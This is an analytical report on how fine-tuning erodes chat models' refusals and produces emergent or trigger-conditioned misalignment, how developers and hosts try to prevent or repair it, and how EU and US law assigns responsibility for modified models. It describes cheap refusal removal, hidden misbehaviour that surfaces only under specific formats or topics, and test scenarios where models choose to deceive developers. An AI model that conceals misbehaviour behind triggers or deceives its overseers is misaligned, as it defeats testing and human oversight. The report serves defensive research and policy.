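Henderson and colleagues' claim was about closed models that customers can fine-tune, so the events of 2026 have not refuted it, but it now applies to fewer models. OpenAI is ending its public fine-tuning service, and Microsoft restricts GPT-5 fine-tuning to invited customers. The claim still applies to Google's tunable Gemini models and, for some months yet, to the older OpenAI models at Microsoft.

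Their policy advice needs a change of emphasis. They recommended that policymakers focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed. In 2024 a customer could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, so the distinction did not separate models that outsiders could retrain from those they could not. It separates them much better now that the newest OpenAI models are closed to public fine-tuning and recent open models are available to everyone. Oversight of use is still necessary because it is one of the few options left after a developer has published the weights.

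Hosted training of open models has features of both kinds of access. When a customer trains and runs a Qwen model on Amazon's servers, Amazon supervises the model, although its original weights are public. That supervision ends if the customer downloads the trained version from a host that permits it. Who holds the retrained weights is therefore a better guide to what a provider can still prevent than whether the original model was open.

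## Preventing and reversing the damage

People who want to protect a chat model's safety behaviour have one of three aims. Some are fine-tuning a model in good faith on new text, perhaps posts from a motoring forum, and want it to keep its refusals. Others want to repair a model that is already damaged. Developers about to publish a model's weights want it to stay safe even if other people try to remove its safeguards.

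Preventing accidental damage and preventing deliberate misuse need different methods because different people control the training. A well-meaning modifier will be willing to add safety examples or remove bad data, while a hostile one will skip every precaution they can. A developer can make it hard for a hostile modifier to get dangerous biological knowledge from a model by never teaching it any, but that doesn't help a company whose support assistant has started swearing at customers.

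### Adding safety examples

The simplest precaution is to mix harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, into the new text. Someone fine-tuning a model on 10,000 forum replies might add 500 of these pairs. If training on the forum replies makes the model less likely to refuse, the loss on those 500 examples rises, and later updates make refusals more likely again.

The LiSA method does something similar by alternating between updates on the new data and updates on safety data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on harmful requests with compliant answers, then asked for malicious code. Without any defence, they carried out 95.1% of the requests on average. With LiSA they carried out 47.4%, slightly less than the 52.0% they carried out before fine-tuning. The rate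 before fine-tuning is high partly because the judge model counted any answer that engaged with a request as carrying it out, even if the result was not clearly dangerous.

With LiSA, the models refused 10.8% of harmless requests that merely sounded alarming, compared with 4.3% for the original models. One of them, Mistral 7B, failed all 164 programming problems in a standard test and produced text such as "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that that that". The judge counted unusable answers as harmless, so some of Mistral's apparent safety may be due to lost ability.

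Training a model to refuse harmful requests also does not teach it how to speak to someone who asks an ordinary question, such as one about brake pads. Anyone who fine-tunes on rude forum replies but wants a polite model would have to add polite answers to ordinary questions too.

### Screening the text before training

Whoever fine-tunes the model can also leave out the examples most likely to do damage. A word filter will find slurs, but training on Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions, weakens refusals even though it contains few slurs. Two newer methods filter examples by how the model responds to them.

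The first uses persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure needs only a description of a trait, such as cruelty, to find the matching direction in a model's activations. It compares the model's average activations in two groups of answers:

v = mean(h in answers with the trait) − mean(h in answers without it)

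To screen a training example, the modifier compares the model's activations on the example with its activations on the answer it would have given by itself:

score = (h for the training answer − h for the model's own answer) · v

Suppose a user says they failed their driving test for the third time. A reply that tells them to buy a bus pass and stop endangering children would get a high score for cruelty. A reply with tips on parallel parking would score near zero, because the model would have written something like it anyway.

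Persona vectors can detect problems that content filters miss. In the experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues on false versions of news events, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, though both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. On the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, the false news scored higher than the true versions. But two kinds of false text that did different amounts of damage got similar scores, so the vectors are better at finding suspicious data than at predicting how much harm it will do.

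The second method uses gradients. The gradient of a training example describes how training on it would change the weights, so two examples that look unrelated can still push a model in the same direction. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored each example by

score = g(training example) · g(unsafe answers)

where each g is a gradient in compressed form. They applied this to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular instruction collection, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of about 43,000 unsafe answers. Gradients are expensive to compute, so they used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and only its last four layers. The scoring then took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

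They trained three small models on the remaining data and tested them with an automated attack, which adds text to a harmful request and adjusts that text to make the model comply. For comparison, they trained other copies on all the data, and others on the data left after a judge model removed the 20% it rated least safe. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Model | All data | Judge model's selection | Gradient selection |
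|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative change for Qwen3. The model's attack success rate fell by about 11 percentage points, so the attack still worked more than a third of the time. Even so, the gradient method was clearly more effective than the judge model, which made almost no difference when given the same examples.

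The high-scoring examples looked harmless. They more often included error messages from failed programs, arithmetic word problems, and simple requests for code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers like these may reinforce a general habit of complying immediately, though they stress that this is only a possible explanation.

Gradients were less consistent at linking insecure code to emergent misalignment. The score ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% in a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Both models were already misaligned, so this is stronger evidence about tracing damage afterwards than about predicting it.

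None of these studies screened forum posts. Screening them could help settle whether offensive content or mere oddness causes the damage, because researchers could check whether the posts with the highest gradient scores are the offensive ones.

### Protecting refusals during training

Whoever runs the training can also change what it rewards. Tian and colleagues developed a method called SAFEHOLD for companies that offer hosted fine-tuning to customers they do not trust. It leaves the customer's data alone and adds two terms to the loss:

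L = L(customer's data) + λ · L(first token) + μ · L(whole refusal)

Both new terms use eight harmful requests that the company chooses in advance. The first term measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply have moved from the original model's. The second is the ordinary training loss on a fixed two-sentence refusal. λ and μ set how much each term counts.

The second term is there because a model can start to refuse and then comply anyway. Tian and colleagues studied a Qwen model after harmful fine-tuning. They looked at 68 requests to which it was 60% to 90% likely to open with a refusal, and in 52 cases it went on to give harmful content.

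The table gives averages over the five models.

| Training | Malicious code requests carried out | Harmless requests refused | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Harmful data with LiSA | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Harmful data with SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

With SAFEHOLD, the models became safer than they were originally, even though all the customer's data was harmful. Both terms contributed. The rate was 71.9% with only the first-token term and 43.3% with only the whole-refusal term.

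The method may work less well in practice. It is sensitive to μ. For one model, harmful compliance was 34.8% at the recommended value, 69.7% at half of it and 59.2% at double. The headline figure is probably optimistic, because it comes from the same tests on which the recommended value gave the best average for every model. The second column is also puzzling, since the undefended models carried out nearly every malicious request but refused most harmless ones.

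Someone fine-tuning a model in good faith could use SAFEHOLD on their own computers, and a company hosting the fine-tuning could impose it on a hostile customer. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights would leave out the extra terms. The eight requests also protect only refusals, so a model trained on insults with SAFEHOLD might refuse to write malware but insult the user while refusing.

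### Two attempts at repair

Two studies of repair seem to contradict each other. In one, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI team took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%.

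Xing and colleagues had much less success repairing Llama 3 8B after training it on popular short tweets. They tried up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the tweets. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, followed by instruction tuning. The instruction data helped more, but even the best results fell well short of the original model. The repaired scores below are calculated from the gaps they report.

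| Test | Original | After tweets | Best repair | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 77.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 14% |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 71.0 | 84.9 | 61% |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 88.8 | 78.8 | 36% |

The control model, trained on long, unpopular tweets, scored 72.1, 89.7 and 68.0 on these tests, so ordinary further training accounts for roughly a third to a half of the loss that the repair failed to recover.

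A more important difference is what each team counted as a successful repair. The OpenAI team wanted GPT-4o to stop giving malicious answers, which it had started giving only after training on insecure code, so retraining only had to suppress a recent habit. Xing and colleagues wanted Llama to answer science questions correctly again, which requires it to reason as well as it used to. After training on the tweets, Llama gave most of its wrong answers without any reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini criticised its attempts over six rounds, Llama skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model, but when Llama criticised its own attempts, its answers got worse. Llama could therefore recover the habit of reasoning with help, though GPT-4o-mini may have supplied some of the reasoning itself.

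The two studies also used different repair data. One used correct code, which directly corrects the insecure code. Xing and colleagues deliberately chose general data, Alpaca, to see whether the damage would fade without training aimed at the tests. That is a fair question about reasoning, but Alpaca is a strange choice for restoring safety, since it weakened the refusals of a similar Llama model in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Nobody tried repairing the model with safety training, so the remaining gap on AdvBench doesn't show that safety training would fail. The models in the two studies also differed greatly in ability, which may matter.

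Even after the successful repair, some of GPT-4o's bad behaviours were still above their original levels. All of them had declined on a wider set of tests, but 180 training steps did not fully reverse the damage. Training on good health advice mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code, the behaviour that started the problem, more often than the model repaired with correct code. Someone repairing a forum-trained model should probably use examples of each behaviour they want back, such as refusals of harmful requests and polite answers to the sort of question the forum's users mocked.

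### Damage that general tests miss

A model can pass the usual tests after a repair and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* reports experiments on this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. On the standard eight questions, at most 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When instructed to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, nearly all to two of the questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so a small amount of damage remained after the repair.

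Mixing the good conversations with the insecure code, instead of adding them afterwards, left far more hidden damage.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Anyone who tested these GPT-4o models with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong. A plausible reason the order of the data matters is that a mixture keeps rewarding bad code until training ends, so the model does best by learning to behave badly in one setting and well in the others. When the good conversations come last, training no longer rewards the bad behaviour. This fits the OpenAI team's advice to check the data near the end of training most carefully.

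The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In the seafood recipe experiment, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model trained on a football forum along with ordinary conversations could likewise give polite answers in most conversations and offensive ones when someone mentions a referee. Its developer should test it with prompts about the forum's subjects, written in the style of the forum's users.

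The same paper qualifies an earlier result, in which training on insecure code seemed to cause no broad misalignment if the users in the training data had asked for the code for teaching purposes. That still holds for ordinary questions, but when the prompt also mentioned preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers from a GPT-4.1 model trained this way were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

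A third precaution, called inoculation prompting, has a similar weakness. The modifier adds to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction and not with its normal character. It worked on ordinary questions, but harmless instructions could bring the misalignment back. One such instruction, given to a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code, was to be "maximally truth-seeking". An instruction to speak plainly and not worry about offending people had an especially strong effect. Someone training a deliberately blunt chatbot on forum text might well write that instruction, and inoculation could then fail.

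These precautions still reduce the damage when a trigger is present, but safe answers to general questions aren't enough to show that a model is safe.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Any defence has to be built into a model before its weights are made public. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can undo earlier attempts to make open models resistant to tampering. They instead kept dangerous biology out of the pretraining data.

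The filter starts with a list of technical terms taken from biology papers. Any document containing at least two of the terms goes to a classifier, which decides whether to remove it. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining set. The filtered models resisted retraining on the removed subject more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defences.

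Circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, made filtered models less able to use dangerous information that a user supplies. But none of the defences tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues designed the filter for biology, though they say the method can be applied to other subjects. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biological threats, because much of it is ordinary programming knowledge that a coding model needs.

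### Testing a model as an attacker would

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone with skill and money could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges that require breaking into a system to find a hidden string. After this training, it was still weaker in both fields than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

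OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High level in either field. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

This kind of test is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model's refusals, which someone modifying the model can remove. But it reflects the training methods of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better methods. The comparison with other open models is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if every developer justifies a release by saying the model is only slightly more capable than the last, the capability of open models can rise a long way without any single release seeming to matter.

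### Teaching good behaviour in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, tested adding training text rather than filtering it out. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them on millions of extra documents about AI systems behaving well under pressure, which made up about 1% of its training text. They then gave each model choices between a good and a bad action, for example when it had a chance to deceive its developers. The paper reports that before post-training, the model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time and the model with them 9%. After identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

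The difference also persisted after further training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. This is encouraging for people who modify models with good intentions, although the tests were about how an AI system should behave, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

The extra documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model trained on these documents was then trained on risky financial advice. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended "absolute censorship". Good examples in pretraining may make a model's behaviour more stable under harmless training without protecting it from training that rewards bad answers.

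### Why removal does not work for hateful speech

Filtering pretraining data works best on knowledge that is rare and hard to rediscover, and hateful speech needs no such knowledge. For example, calling everyone from the east bank of a river a thief takes only words that any chat model must know. Even if a developer removed every hateful forum from the pretraining data, the model would still learn from novels and news reports how people express contempt. Someone could then fine-tune it on their own collection of hateful posts to make it write that way, much as a single pass through /pol/ was enough to make GPT-J write like the board's users.

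Filtering out toxic text might be counterproductive. Li and colleagues found that models which had seen some 4chan posts in pretraining were easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* reports the same pattern, since adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The paper still predicts that filtering will be useful for narrow technical subjects.

For a developer who publishes weights, the defence with the best evidence therefore protects against dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, such as biological weapons. None of these methods would stop a determined person from turning the same model into a hateful chatbot.

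## Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a company trains a polite chat model and publishes its weights. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on posts from a hateful forum and uploads the new version to a download site. A shop owner downloads it to answer customers, and it tells one of them to go back where they came from. The company, the hobbyist, the download site and the shop owner all had some part in that reply.

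| Party | Part in this example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trained the model and published the weights | What the model knows, and whether outsiders can retrain it |
| Modifier | Fine-tuned the model on forum posts | The new training text, the tests and the description of the result |
| Host | Ran the download site | Access through its own site or servers |
| User | Put the model in front of customers | Where the model works and what it is for |

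One company can have several of these roles. Answering for a model can mean paying compensation after it does harm, or having to test and document it beforehand. The laws discussed below mostly concern testing and documentation.

### The argument that the modifier alone should answer

The simplest answer puts all the responsibility on the modifier, for three reasons.

1. The modifier caused the change in the model's behaviour.
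2. The original developer could not have prevented it.
3. Courts and regulators can find the modifier and hold them to account.

The first premise is strong for a hateful chatbot, because GPT-J wrote like a /pol/ regular only after Kilcher trained it to. But a modifier can also cause damage unintentionally, as when a company weakens a model's refusals by teaching it to write better emails. That company would be at fault mainly if it released the model without testing it. Skipping such tests seems common, since none of the 12 community models Hawkins and colleagues examined had published safety results.

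The case for holding only the fine-tuner responsible is weaker when the harm depends on dangerous knowledge, because the developer also contributed to that harm. Ten training examples can make a model willing to help with a weapon, but whatever it knows about weapons came from the developer's pretraining.

Whether the developer could have prevented the change also depends on the harm. No developer can publish a capable chat model and guarantee that it will never write insults, but a developer can leave specialist biology out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. It can also decide not to publish the weights.

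Some modifiers can be identified. Kilcher published under his own name, and Abliteration is a company with customers. Many others are known only by pseudonyms such as v2ray. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Hugging Face has more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

Two parties can be responsible for different parts of the same harm, so even if all three premises were true, they would not show that the modifier *alone* should answer for it. If a saw's guard comes off with one clip, an owner who removes it is responsible for the result, but the manufacturer may also be responsible for making the guard so easy to remove.

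### Tracing a model's origins

Sometimes people know who modified a model but not which model they started from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Its foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

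The report's clearest example is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Its maker, Anysphere, built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Before then, anyone who found a fault in Moonshot's model would not have known to warn Cursor's users, though people harmed by Composer 2 would have known to complain to Anysphere.

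Businesses can adopt these models without leaving a sales record. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, and one of the models handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or signed a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

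Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Both would be useful for any modified model, because they would connect a product to everyone who had trained the models inside it. They would work best for companies with a reputation to lose, since an anonymous uploader can leave these records blank or lie.

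The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. That proposal addresses their main worry, dependence on China, but does little about modification. It would exclude a carefully tested version of Qwen but permit a version of Meta's Llama trained on 4chan.

### The case for free modification

Any duty on people who modify models has to allow for good reasons to do so, such as building moderation tools or writing convincing villains. Some people also object to a few companies deciding what everyone's software may discuss, and a rule that lets those companies approve every modification would not satisfy them.

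Safety research depends on this freedom too. Much of the evidence about emergent misalignment comes from researchers who deliberately trained models to behave badly. A law requiring every modified model to refuse as often as the original would have made many of those experiments illegal.

People who modify a model are still responsible for what happens next, even though these are good arguments for letting them modify it. A novelist who runs a cruel character on a laptop affects almost nobody else. Someone who uses the same model to answer a shop's customers, or to post thousands of messages on a forum, affects people who never agreed to take part. Rules that apply when someone releases a model or uses it on the public would not restrict most private experiments.

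Publishing the weights is harder to judge, because a model shared with other novelists is also available to people who want to harass someone. A reasonable minimum would be to ask the publisher to name the original model, describe the training text and report the new version's results on a standard safety test. This would take a hobbyist some time, but it would not stop anyone from releasing an unusual model.

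### A duty on developers to foresee retraining

Some people would hold the original developer responsible for what others predictably do to its model. This is fair only if developers can predict the retraining and take useful precautions against it.

Developers can predict that someone will remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this takes little training. The House report gives a recent example involving the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, retraining cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. Developers can also expect someone to train a model on a hateful forum, even if they cannot predict which one.

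The useful steps a developer can take again depend on the harm. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, so a duty to run such tests is practical for a large company. Testing cannot rule out that someone will make a model hateful, since this is already known to be possible. A duty to prevent hateful versions would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models.

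California came close to adopting the more practical kind of duty with SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under a draft before the California Legislature, a developer could be exempted from some requirements only if it had reasonable assurance that its model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, even after later modifications by others. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, "post-training modification" included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The draft concerned what a model could do once its refusals were gone, which a developer can test.

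Duties on the original developer are not enough by themselves. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that people who modify a model can make it more capable or compromise its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. One remedy is to regulate modifiers directly, but a regulator could hardly inspect 100,000 versions of Qwen, and the paper also notes that modifiers are numerous and diverse.

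It also makes sense to divide the duties by what each party can know. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of a medical software company that adapts a general chat model for clinics. The model's developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the original model. Making the software company answer for everything would make it responsible for faults it has no good way to detect.

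### A duty on hosts

Companies that train or run models for customers can check both the training text and the resulting model, so it is reasonable to expect them to act on what they find. A download site has only the finished weights and whatever the uploader writes about them.

Removing a model from a download site helps, but it can come too late to stop copies from spreading, as it did with GPT-4chan. Requiring a test of every model before publication would avoid that delay, but the testing would be hard to do well. Giving the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench to 100,000 versions of Qwen would produce 44 million answers for a judge model to score. If the test wrongly failed 1% of harmless models, the site would block about 1,000 of them. Models that swear while giving good advice would probably wrongly fail most often, because judge models tend to give rude language lower scores.

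A more practical duty would be to investigate complaints, restrict models that turn out to be dangerous and require uploaders to say what they modified. Hugging Face can already restrict downloads.

The European Commission (2025) considers a developer who uploads a model to another company's site to be the model's provider, the party with the main legal duties under European rules on AI models. The company that stores the file does not become the provider by doing so, though it may have duties under other laws.

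### What a licence can require

A developer can also try to control modified versions through its licence, though licences for open models vary widely. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that does not restrict what people use the model for. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires people to follow an acceptable use policy, which prohibits harassment and threats, among other things.

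Such terms are difficult to enforce because the developer has to discover the breach and then find someone to pursue. The Llama 3.1 licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to begin its name with "Llama". GPT4chan-8B, which v2ray built on Llama 3.1 8B, does not follow this rule. If a developer does not enforce a rule that anyone can check from a model's name, it seems unlikely to discover what people do with the model in private.

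EU law gives developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is among the most advanced. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission says a licence may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore probably prohibit using the model to threaten people and keep the exemption, but could not prohibit retraining it.

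A licence also fails the Commission's definition of free and open-source if it requires users above a certain size to enter a separate agreement. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate such agreements. Models released under those licences would not count as free and open-source, even though anyone can download them.

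### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most chat models, but it does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing that went into training the original model.

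A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two to predict the token and about four to work out how the weights should change. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The first row gives the size of one training run by Xing and colleagues. The second is for a hypothetical run training the same model on all 134.5 million of Kilcher's posts, assuming 50 tokens per post.

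| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One run on popular tweets | 1.2 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| All of Kilcher's /pol/ posts | 6.7 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| One third of the original training | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

The one-third threshold is about four million times the computing needed for the run on tweets, and more than 700 times that needed to train on three and a half years of /pol/ posts. LoRA needs somewhat less computing than the formula gives, so a LoRA run would be even further below the threshold.

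If a modifier does not know how much computing the developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others. The run on tweets still used less than 1/500,000 of the lower threshold.

The few modifiers who cross the threshold have duties only for their own changes. They must document the modification, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training text. If the original was one of the most advanced models, they must also assess and reduce its systemic risks. For other models, none of these duties requires the new version to be polite or to refuse any request.

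#### Status in late 2026

The one-third threshold still appears in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

That enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies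 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

The European Commission justifies the line in its guidelines partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. But the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. That could work with a business customer, but it is little help when companies like Airbnb and DoorDash download a model without a commercial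 agreement, and no help with an anonymous hobbyist.

### Whether computing power measures a change in behaviour

The one-third line has some advantages. A modifier can calculate the computing needed before training starts, and no judge model has to interpret answers. Because the line is relative, it applies equally to large and small models. A modification that crosses it will also have used a great deal of text, which matters for copyright. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications cross the line now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

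Computing power, though, is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. When Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same 100 ordinary examples in two ways, full training made it far less safe and LoRA made it slightly safer. The two runs needed broadly similar amounts of computing, and both were far below any legal threshold. Editing the weights to remove refusals, as Abliteration did, can involve no training on new text.

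The Zhipu figure of $4,400 allows a rough comparison at a larger scale. If a powerful chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $4,400 pays for about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a thousandth of the lowest fixed threshold for the most advanced models, yet the fine-tuning removed nearly all of the model's refusals.

The Commission's underlying test could in principle cover such a case, because it is based on whether systemic risk has changed significantly, and computing is only an indicator of that. A regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals meets the test. The FAQ makes this less likely, since it describes the exceptional cases as those above the one-third computing threshold.

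Testing behaviour directly would be more relevant. A rule could require anyone who publishes a modified chat model to report its harmful compliance rate beside the original's. Scores vary by chance between training runs, so the rule should not depend on small changes, but even an imprecise test would detect a fall in refusal rate from 95% to 5%.

EU law already regulates some AI systems by what they do, and a new ban covers systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban also prohibits putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It covers images, video and audio, so it would not apply to a chatbot that only writes insults, but it shows that legislators can require safeguards without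 measuring training compute.

A separate EU rule is based on the purpose of a modified system. Someone whose changes make an AI system high-risk may become its new provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A company that adapted a chat model to rank job applicants could therefore have new duties even if it did very little training. The main rules for such uses will not apply until December 2027.

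### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds compulsory independent audits.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3 8B took about 1/140 of that, so the law does not cover it or any ordinary fine-tuned version of it. The law probably does not cover any of the 4chan models discussed earlier either.

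SB 53 is less clear about someone who modifies a model near or above the threshold. A model's computing total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company downloads a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁴, the new version passes 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. The company used only a fiftieth of that amount. On the most natural reading it has no duties under SB 53, although someone could argue that the original training counts towards its total.

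Illinois legislators considered an amendment to SB 315 under which the original developer would not be the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person. The modifier would be, but only if they met the definition themselves. An engrossed version of the bill has no such passage. As enacted, the Illinois law includes later fine-tuning in the 10²⁶ total, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Because the three laws share their main definitions, they probably all exclude most people who make small changes to a very large model.

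SB 53 gives original developers some reason to think about retraining. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification, so a developer who publishes a frontier model's weights has to publish a transparency report by the time of release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a few specified routes such as help with a biological weapon. A careful assessment of an open model would have to cover what the model could do without its refusals. A chatbot that only produced hateful text would fall well outside the definition.

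These laws will apply to more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If developers publish some of these models' weights, outsiders will be able to retrain models far more capable than Llama 3 8B. Under the most natural reading of SB 53, someone who spent a few thousand dollars removing such a model's refusals would still not count as a frontier developer.
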